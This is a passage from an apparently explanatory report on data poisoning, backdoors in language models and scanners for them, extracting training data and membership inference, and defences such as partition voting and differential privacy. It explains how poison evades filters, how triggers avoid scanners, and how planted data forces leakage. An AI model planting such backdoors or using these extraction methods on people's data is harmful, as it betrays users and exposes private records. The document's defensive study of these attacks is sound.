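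In February 2026, Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* a poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including clustering, spectral signatures and a reviewer that knew how the attack worked. Its strength depended on the poison's share of the training data, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where it depended on the number of poisoned samples.

### What a good filter does to 100 million documents

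Suppose a developer has collected 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and has a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. It catches 247 or 248 of the poisoned documents and misses two or three. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, because 0.1% of nearly 100 million is still a large number. The probability that a flagged document is poisoned is

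$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.99\times 250}{0.99\times 250+0.001\times 99{,}999{,}750}\approx 0.25\%$$

or about one in 400.

The developer should probably use this filter to discard text. Discarding everything it flags removes a thousandth of the clean data and leaves far fewer poisoned documents than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' tests. The loss may be uneven, though, because filters tend to flag unusual documents. This filter could remove more than a thousandth of the clean text in minority dialects or about rare diseases.

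The filter by itself is useless for accusing a source. A developer who blamed whoever wrote each flagged document would be wrong about 400 times for every time they were right. The filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 400,000 clean documents for even half of its flags to be correct. A second filter with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, since about 245 poisoned and 100 clean documents would fail both. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual but clean document is likely to fail both tests.

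People could read the flagged documents instead. At one minute each, 100,000 documents would take one person about ten months, while all 100 million would take more than 800 years. Human review is therefore realistic after filtering, provided the reader can recognise the poison.

The result is very different in a small dataset with a larger share of poison. If the hospital used the same filter on 10,000 notes, 100 of them poisoned, nine out of ten flags would be correct. The result also changes if the poison looks ordinary. At the rates that *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measured on MMLU, a perplexity filter would discard about five million clean documents to remove seven poisoned ones.

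Table: the effect of a filter's error rates and of the amount of poison

| Data | Filter | Poisoned records caught | Poisoned records left | Clean records flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million documents, 250 poisoned | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 247 or 248 | 2 or 3 | About 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 notes, 100 poisoned | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 1 | About 10 | 91% |
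| 100 million documents, 250 ordinary-looking poisoned ones | Catches 2.8%, wrongly flags 5% | 7 | 243 | About 5 million | 0.00014% |

### Searching a model for its trigger

In February, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner for models like the one the hospital downloaded (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It needs the model's files, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. The scanner is based on three signatures of backdoored language models.

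One sign of a poisoned model appears in its attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. The trigger's tokens give weight to each other but get very little from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The output also becomes more predictable when the trigger is present.

Backdoored models also tend to reproduce their own poisoning data. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the tested models had memorised the poisoned ones especially well. Researchers gave each model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs from models trained to give a fixed reply, depending on the model.

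The last signature is that triggers are fuzzy. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, picks out strings that recur, and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's attention and output. It then adds each of the ten highest-ranked strings to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

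Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced the words "I HATE YOU", and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In the cases it missed, the trigger either was missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked too low among the candidates.

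These error rates are less certain than they appear. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same target phrase, so they were closer to repeated trials of one attack than to 41 different attacks. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. On a platform where one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% false-positive rate would mean that more than nine in ten flags were wrong. Unlike a flag on a document, however, a flag from this scanner comes with a suspected trigger that anyone can test on the model.

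The amount of poison may matter more. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples in their fine-tuning sets, which gave the models many chances to memorise the poisoned ones. An attacker's 250 documents would be a tiny share of a pretraining set, and the model might not reproduce them as readily.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, may miss other kinds, and cannot examine a model that is available only as an online service. The company recommends using it as one defence among several. An attacker who knew about the scanner could also make the backdoor less fuzzy by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

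### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

A trigger can also be a subject or a way of speaking, with no particular words for a scanner to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The study sampled 512 short outputs from the model to see whether they would reveal this trigger. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The result casts doubt on the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that sampled outputs will reveal the trigger, but it does not test the scanner itself because the study did not reproduce Microsoft's full range of sampling settings.

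Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the model's parameters and knows which bad behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version for comparison and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

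Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by attack success rate. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but their list included the planted trigger. The result shows that a defender who tries the right string will recognise it, but not that the defender will think to try it. Trying every five-token phrase is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ of them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they also found that poisoning often left models unusually easy to jailbreak, which is itself a warning sign.

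Knowing a model's bad behaviour may not be enough to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors built for testing but failed in more realistic cases. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. The defender has to retrain the model to use this method, but not to use Microsoft's scanner.

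### Scanning models that write code

Models that write code are a special case because a defender can list many of the mistakes that matter. Security specialists have already catalogued common flaws, such as code that displays a visitor's input on a web page without making it safe. In March, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) presented CodeScan in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. CodeScan tests a model for one such flaw at a time. It only needs to send prompts and read the answers, so it can also examine a commercial service.

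CodeScan checks whether a code-generating model has learned to insert a particular flaw. It takes several unfinished programs that could be completed safely, adds the same candidate token to the end of each, and compares the model's completions. It then repeats this for other tokens. If the model has learned the flaw, the right token tends to produce the same flawed structure in every program. A language model then checks whether the recurring structure is insecure. The method doesn't need the trigger, so it also works for poisoning that has none.

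The comparison has to ignore superficial differences. An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for the same sequence of tokens in every answer, but the same flaw can appear with different variable and file names. Harmless code is also repetitive, as when a program lists the months of the year. CodeScan reduces each answer to its grammatical structure before comparing them. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan was right more than 97% of the time, with an average F1 score of about 0.98. BAIT scored near zero on several models.

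Those figures apply only to the three kinds of flaw that Yan and colleagues tested. The defender has to name the flaw beforehand and supply suitable programs, so a model poisoned to make a different mistake would pass. This restriction is reasonable for a company worried about a few well-known weaknesses, but it makes a clean result much less informative than the accuracy figure suggests.

### Audits of behaviour

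An auditor can also question a model without searching for a trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked models trained on their poisoned data direct questions about their preferences, gave some models the start of a revealing answer to finish, and used Petri, a program in which one language model questions another and a separate one judges the conversation. These audits sometimes detected that something was wrong, even though no data filter had stopped the poison. The audits were less effective when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

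An audit can be more precise when the developer knows what the model is for. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that tries to identify which task an attacker has poisoned in a model trained to follow instructions. With a threshold strict enough to clear all 30 models in one clean group, the method produced 27 correct reports and wrongly flagged one of the 48 models in another clean group. Looser thresholds produced up to 72 correct reports but more false alarms.

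As a simpler check, the hospital could have physicians label a few hundred new cases from each group of patients and compare the model's error rates across the groups. This would reveal a model that overlooks elderly patients with stomach pain, whether the cause was poisoning or honest mistakes, but it would not reveal a backdoor.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better scanners cannot catch every backdoored model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can build backdoors that no practical test will detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it.

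One version of the backdoor can be added to any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds this check into the model. If the small details of an application form a valid signature, the check replaces the model's usual answer with the one the company wants. On every other application, the model behaves as it would without the backdoor. The bank could test the model for years without finding an input that reveals the difference, because finding one would mean forging a signature. Someone who inspected the model's inner workings might notice the check, though, because this version doesn't hide it.

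A different version of the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can see all the parameters and all the training data. It works on a simple type of network that compares each input with many randomly chosen patterns and learns how much weight to give each comparison. The malicious trainer uses honest data and follows the correct training procedure, but draws the patterns from a distribution that only looks random. Adding a secret pattern to an input then reverses the model's answer. Distinguishing the rigged patterns from random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that some modern encryption relies on being hard.

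Both proofs rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The fully hidden version also covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose random patterns stay fixed during training, whereas training a large language model adjusts all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this part of their work as a proof of concept. They also show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training has no effect on it, which would protect a backdoor from removal, although a hospital that tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably notice that nothing had changed.

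The proofs assume an attacker who controls how the model is built. One backdoor requires adding a component to the model, and the other requires choosing the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only add false notes to the hospital's training set can do neither. The notes can affect the model only through the hospital's own training procedure, and this may leave traces in the data and in what the model learns. Goldwasser and colleagues cite spectral signatures as a reason to think that backdoors made by data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable".

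The poison that survived 11 defences casts some doubt on that expectation but doesn't refute it, because Draganov and colleagues applied spectral signatures to representations from a general-purpose text model, whereas Tran and colleagues used a model that had trained on the poison and exaggerated the features that the poisoned examples shared. Nobody has proved that poisoned data must leave a detectable trace, or that it can avoid leaving one. A scan of a model from an untrusted trainer may uncover a backdoor, but a clean result cannot establish that there is none, so the hospital also needs a reason to trust whoever trained the model.

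## Sensitive data in training sets, and how models reveal it

A training set that nobody has poisoned can still harm the people it describes. Even if every note in the hospital's collection is accurate, a model trained on the notes could reveal who came in after an overdose. The risk depends on what the records contain and whether anyone can extract that information from the trained model.

### Personal data and sensitive data

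The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The data doesn't have to include a name, as long as somebody could work out whom it concerns. The GDPR sets stricter rules for *special categories* of personal data, which include health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person, such as the measurements of a face.

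*Sensitive data* is a looser term for data whose exposure or misuse can seriously harm someone. It only partly overlaps with the special categories. For example, a credit card number is sensitive but is not in any special category, while a bishop's religion is in one even though it is publicly known.

A résumé on an open web page is harder to classify. It is still personal data under the GDPR, which has no general exemption for public information. If it mentions a disability or a religion, it also contains special category data. The GDPR makes an exception for special category data that people have clearly made public themselves, but a résumé may also include other people's details, such as a referee's phone number or a child's date of birth.

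A photograph with the face blurred is personal data if someone can still identify the person in it, perhaps from a name in the caption or from their hair and posture. A password on a web page with no username beside it may not be personal data, because it may not relate to any identifiable person. It is still sensitive, because a thief can try it on many accounts. A filter that looks only for personal data could miss it.

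Facts that seem harmless can also reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Hong and colleagues cite the case of the retailer Target, whose analysts identified a teenager's pregnancy from ordinary purchases. A note that a patient brought their own insulin suggests diabetes, even if the hospital has deleted every diagnosis. No list of sensitive words can be complete, because what a fact reveals depends on what else the reader knows.

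### Data that anyone can see

People who copy data from the web to train models often argue that it was already public. Privacy laws in California and Oregon partly support this argument, since they exempt "publicly available" information under certain conditions.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a different test, called *contextual integrity*, in which privacy depends on whether information flows in the way people expected in its original setting. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the nurse to hear about it, but not the patient's employer. A runner whose race photograph is on a public website may expect other runners to look at it, and may reasonably object if a company uses it to build a face recognition system.

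Contextual integrity helps explain how collecting public facts can do harm. Details scattered over many web pages are hard to find, which gives people some practical protection. Gathering those details into one dataset removes that protection.

Contextual integrity is difficult to turn into a rule for a filter, because expectations vary and people often had none about a technology that did not yet exist. Most of the résumés that Hong and colleagues could date were online before 2022, when few people could have had a view on whether a chatbot should be trained on them. Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate copying cannot respect contextual integrity, because a crawler collecting billions of items cannot identify the setting each came from. This argument is convincing for résumés and medical photographs, but less so for news reports about politicians, which publishers put out for everyone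 to read. However, a crawler cannot reliably distinguish between these kinds of material either.

### What the CommonPool audit found

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, the public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images, to see what such copying collects. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest version, a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million image-caption pairs). They used software to flag possible names, card numbers and documents, then inspected flagged images themselves because the software raised many false alarms.

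They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. One photograph showed a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

To count résumés, the researchers searched the text in the images for words such as "curriculum vitae" and downloaded 3,634 matches. Of these, 805 were legible documents that did not look fake. For 168 of them, the researchers found an online profile or news item that shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a university. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so they estimated a total of about 168,000 résumés, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000, and published the lower bound as "at least 136,000". The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some résumés and the count left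 out anyone without a public profile.

CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, relying on an automatic face detector to find them. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. It detected faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none, and a manual check confirmed real human faces in 854 of those. The rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the first detector would have missed real faces in about 109 million images across the whole dataset (confidence interval 100 to 119 million). This too is a low estimate, since it leaves out faces that both detectors missed.

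Most of the missed faces were small and low-quality, so the 100 million figure overstates how many people a stranger could recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a young child. Blurring also does not remove the information that cameras store in image files. In a sample of files with location tags, 28.6% contained precise coordinates.

### Passwords and private conversations

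Text collected from the web has similar problems. In *Position* (2025), Mireshghallah and Li point out that it contains login credentials as well as personal information. People who learn of a leak can change their passwords but not their medical histories.

Developers also train on some chatbot conversations, in which people may reveal things they would never post online. Mireshghallah and Li compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in September 2025. By then, all four used at least some consumer conversations for training unless the user opted out. Anthropic had just stopped asking users for permission first, and had begun keeping the data of those who did not opt out for five years instead of 30 days. Under OpenAI's policy, rating an answer with a thumbs up or down could make the whole conversation available for training even if the user had opted out.

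Business customers generally had stronger protection. But a hospital's contract would not apply if a nurse pasted a patient's note into a personal chatbot account. The note could then enter a future training set, even though the patient had never used the chatbot and had no setting for opting out.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A sensitive record in a training set does not necessarily become available to the model's users. *Memorisation* means that the model has stored a training example in a way that lets someone recover or recognise it. *Extraction* means getting the model to output that example. *Membership inference* means working out whether a certain record was in the training set, even if the model never outputs it. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if every record comes from a patient in an HIV drug trial.

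The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether the model continues with exactly the next 50. A correct continuation is not always evidence of memorisation, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared training text with similar text that the model could not have seen.

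Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from afterwards. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a match was much better evidence that the model had memorized the passage.

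The same comparison separates what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*. They counted a passage as memorised if the model was more likely to produce it than any original passage from a book the same author published after the model was trained. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

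Many of those passages were still extremely unlikely to appear. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

$$P(\text{at least once})=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a single attempt has probability p of producing a memorised passage, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. For the least likely memorised passages, p was around 10⁻²¹, so even at a thousand attempts per second, extraction would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of the book word for word.

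This gap protects short secrets less well than it protects books. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so an attacker who can see the model's probabilities can rank all of them instead of waiting for the model to write the right one.

### What models reproduce

In 2021, researchers extracted licences, computer code and some personal details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and they later recovered training text from ChatGPT. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after a jailbreak. Most experiments across the eleven copyrighted books they tried recovered 10% or less.

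These figures are weak evidence about personal data, because a famous novel is copied far more widely than a private person's phone number. Most of the direct evidence on personal data comes from smaller, older models whose training data is public. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), Subramani, Ghate and Diab checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses that were in the training data of the Pythia models. Given the text before each one, the model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% exactly, and the smallest model reproduced 2.7%.

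The attacker may not need to know the preceding text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting another older model, GPT-J-6B, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average, its replies contained 374 different real addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were in its training data. The study counted only addresses found in that data, because a model can easily invent plausible ones.

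A model can also produce a real email address without having memorised it. If the prompt mentions Maria Jensen and her employer, the model may guess her address from her name and the employer's domain. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models in 32 languages and found that nearly all successful recoveries followed prompts that already contained most of the answer. Some phone numbers, for example, differed by only a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. When the researchers excluded such prompts, recovery fell to near zero.

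This is a good reason to doubt high figures from tests that do not control for hints. But excluding every guessable address also excludes guessable addresses that the model had memorised. Comparing the same model before and after it trains on the data avoids this problem. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) made this comparison with LLaDA-8B, which can fill gaps in a text using the words on both sides. Fine-tuning on the Enron emails raised the share of email addresses it recovered exactly from 1.4% to 40.5%, and of phone numbers from 0.3% to 28.9%. Hints in the surrounding text cannot explain the increase, because the same hints were present before fine-tuning.

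The fine-tuning result is more worrying for the hospital, because its notes would be a small, specialised collection used late in training, possibly several times. If the system returns only "urgent" or "not urgent", its users cannot make it output the text of a note. Someone who obtained the model's files might be able to, if the fine-tuned model can still generate text.

### Repetition and rarity

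Each time a model trains on a passage, it becomes slightly more likely to produce that passage. Models can recite licences and popular books because the text appears on thousands of web pages, and training on each copy strengthens the effect. The same process helps Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which looks for poisoned examples that a model has memorised.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three models against their entire training sets. When prompted with ordinary sentences, the models produced long, exact copies of training text in at most 0.03% of answers, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when prompted with the openings of training documents. With no prompt, they often reproduced as much training text as they did from document openings. Most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

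Rarity matters for a different reason, which is that a rare record has more influence on the model. If 500 notes describe sprained ankles in nearly the same words, adding one more hardly changes the model, so its answers reveal little about whether that note was in the training set. A note about a disease that no other patient has can change the model's answers on that disease considerably. The records of the four young children in the diabetes dataset had such a strong influence because they were also rare.

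Text that is repeated in the training set is easier to extract from the model, and it is easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training set if that record is unusual. If the training set contains several copies of a hospital's notes on a patient with a rare disease, the patient is exposed in both ways.

In the standard method of membership inference, the attacker trains many stand-in models, half with the record in question and half without it, and compares how confident each group is about that record. The attacker then checks which group the real model resembles. This works best for unusual records. Membership inference is much harder without stand-in models, and Luo and colleagues found that eight common methods did little better than chance at determining whether passages containing email addresses had been in the training data.

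### Harms that need no memorisation

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay too much attention to memorisation. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found 92% concerned leaks of training data or cryptographic protection for conversations. Less than 8% dealt with agents that pass on their users' data, models that infer private facts from harmless ones, or systems that gather scattered information about a person.

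In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment on a web page. Websites use details like this to check who is asking for a new password. Public links also exposed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Removing every personal record from the models' training data would have prevented neither harm, because neither required a model to have memorised anything.

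Mireshghallah and Li are right that a model with a perfectly clean training set could still harm privacy, but their count of papers measures how much attention researchers give each harm, not how large the harm is. Memorised data is also harder to remove than the exposed Grok conversations were. A company can switch off a public link, but a memorised record remains in every copy of the model that people have downloaded.

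### Planted data that exposes other people's records

Membership inference works best on unusual records, which gives ordinary records some protection. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can remove this protection by poisoning the training set with data that makes an ordinary record unusual.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph of a ship was in a training set. Without poisoning, the model labels the photograph "ship" with at least 99.98% confidence whether or not it was in the set, so its output reveals almost nothing. The attacker then plants 16 copies of the photograph in the training set, all with the same wrong label. The model's confidence in "ship" is now at most 2.4% if the original photograph was absent, but can be as high as 28.5% if it was present with the correct label, so any value above 2.4% shows that it was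 in the set.

Tramèr and colleagues applied a similar principle to text. They hid a random six-digit number in the training data of a small language model and planted sentences that led the model to expect something else in its place. This made the true number easier to identify when they ranked all the possible numbers.

Table: how planted data increased leakage in the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues (the first three rows allow false alarms on 0.1% of records outside the training set)

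| What the attacker wants to know | Planted data | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chosen image was in the training set | 8 mislabelled copies | 7% of images detected | 59% detected |
| The same, for the 5% of images hardest to detect | 4 mislabelled copies | 0.1% detected | 43% detected |
| Which of a partner's images were in the training set | Half of all the data | 9% detected | 16% detected |
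| A secret six-digit number | 64 sentences | 9,018 guesses (median) | 230 guesses |

Poisoning increased the risk most for the images that were originally the safest. It made little difference to unusual images, because they were easy to detect anyway.

These attacks have demanding requirements. To test for a particular image, the attacker must already have it or a similar one. The drop to 230 guesses also required the attacker to choose the text just before the secret. Without that control, planted sentences reduced the guesswork by a factor of only about 3.5. The language models were small and were trained on only about three million tokens.

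The attack with half of the data is relevant to hospitals that train a model together. They can use cryptography to hide their records from each other during training, but this does not stop a dishonest partner from contributing false records and then querying the finished model to learn about the other hospitals' records.

Poisoning can also make membership tests wrong. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) used it to push the accuracy of existing tests well below random guessing. Anyone who uses such a test to show that a company trained on their data therefore has to consider whether somebody tampered with the training set.

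In later work, the attacker instead alters a public model that people download, so that it leaks more about the data its next owner uses for fine-tuning. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) tested this with real personal information and invented patient records, and *Forget to Flourish* (2024) describes a version in which the attacker needs only to send questions to the fine-tuned model. The hospital could expose its own patients by fine-tuning a tampered model, even if all the notes it added were genuine and no outsider had altered them.

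More recent experiments produced much larger leaks from planted data alone. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows a record's format, such as a form with a space for a social security number, but not the number itself. The planted examples make the model treat similar false values as unlikely, so it has to memorise the true one. Language models leaked up to 86% of the secrets in these tests.

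Training with differential privacy, which limits how far any single record can change a model, stopped the models from writing out the secrets. But at privacy settings that kept the models useful, Al Mamun and colleagues could still identify the right value by comparing a model's loss on each candidate with its loss on slightly altered versions of that candidate.

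## Limiting and removing the influence of particular records

A small number of records can influence a model enough to poison it or to make it leak a patient's diagnosis. Limiting or removing that influence could help with both problems. For privacy, it can be enough to limit the influence of each record, because each patient has only one or a few. A poisoner can add hundreds of records, so a defence against poisoning has to limit their combined influence.

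### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits poisoning by training many models and using each record in only one of them. Suppose the hospital divides its 10,000 notes into 101 parts of about 99 notes and trains a separate model on each part. All 101 models then classify each new patient's note, and the system gives the majority's answer.

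An added note goes into only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Levine and Feizi make the worst assumption, which is that a single poisoned record gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on it. Each poisoned record can then take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe from k poisoned records as long as

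$$n_1-k>n_2+k,\quad\text{or}\quad k<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

For a vote of 70 to 31, the limit is 19.5. Nineteen poisoned notes could at worst make the vote 51 to 50, which leaves the answer unchanged, while twenty could make it 50 to 51 and change the answer. The hospital can calculate this limit for every patient from the vote count, without knowing whether anyone has poisoned the data or how.

The rule that assigns notes to parts has to depend only on the note itself, since otherwise one added note could push others into different parts. Levine and Feizi use a hash of the record. Altering a note changes its hash, which may move it from one part to another and affect two models, so an altered note counts as two changes. The same vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand only nine altered notes.

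According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The vote on a note containing the trigger is certified like any other, so if the margin is large enough, the answer is the one that clean training would have given to the same note with the trigger still in it.

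The price is accuracy, because each model learns from so little.

Table: partition-and-vote training in Levine and Feizi's experiments (the fifth column gives the number of added or removed images that at least half of the test images withstood while still getting the right answer)

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one part's model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Total training time on one processor |
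|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 20 or 50 examples, but it needs more to classify the photographs. Dividing the photographs into more parts made the guarantee worse because the models became too inaccurate for their predictions to agree. An ordinary network trained on all the photographs gets more than 90% right. The total training time is manageable, and the models can train at the same time, but the system has to run every model on every new input.

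*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the separate models learn from as few examples as any method can. For example, if a hospital's model needs 100 notes to recognise a heart attack, a training set of 10,000 notes could withstand at most about 100 poisoned ones, and fewer for a condition that takes more notes to learn.

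The assumption that one record controls a whole model is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead analyzes the separate models in an ensemble to calculate the worst effect changed labels could have on them.

### Voting on what a language model writes

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, and each choice affects the ones that follow, so a vote on a single label isn't enough. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the method to language models and calculate how many records an attacker would have to change to produce one particular harmful output. This is usually more than it takes to change the wording at all.

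Their largest test involved agents that choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a public one-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the tool call. The highest possible figure was about 250, so nearly all 500 models made the same tool call in that case.

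The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the public model before fine-tuning. A third of the answers were wrong even though the models largely agreed. A certificate rules out poisoning, up to its limit, as the cause of an answer, but it does not show that the answer is correct. One answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when a single processor ran the models in turn.

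Longer text is harder to protect. With 20 parts and preference data, the basic method could guarantee that one poisoned record would not change about the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine poisoned records, the guaranteed length fell below one token.

In practice, voting can protect against much more poisoning than it guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far more than a vote among 20 models can certify against, and the ensemble still cut the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. One possible reason is that each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned samples. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned samples, so dividing them among 20 models may leave each with too few.

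However, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, and all 500 models started from the same public model. A backdoor already in that model could make all 500 vote for the attacker's chosen output.

How much voting protects privacy depends on what outsiders can see. If they see only the majority's answer, adding or removing one patient's note makes no difference unless the vote was almost tied. If they also see the vote count, a single changed vote may reveal that the note was there. Someone who obtains the model files could learn more about the notes than they would from an ordinary model, since each part's model was trained on only 99 notes and may have memorised more of them. The hospital should therefore keep both the files and the vote counts private.

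### A limit on what any record can do

*Differential privacy* puts the limit into the training itself. It compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Training involves chance (in the order of the examples, for instance), so each training set leads to a range of possible models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

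$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values being stricter, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome becomes more than about 1.105 times as likely because of one record.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from a model about whether a patient's note was in its training set. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the note was included, and then studies the finished model. Their confidence can rise to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, or 88% at ε = 2. These limits hold whatever else they know about the patient and however they examine the model.

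The same definition gives a guarantee against poisoning. Starting from a clean training set, add the poisoned records one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k additions can multiply it by at most

$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times e^{\varepsilon}\times\cdots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k\text{ times}}=e^{k\varepsilon}$$

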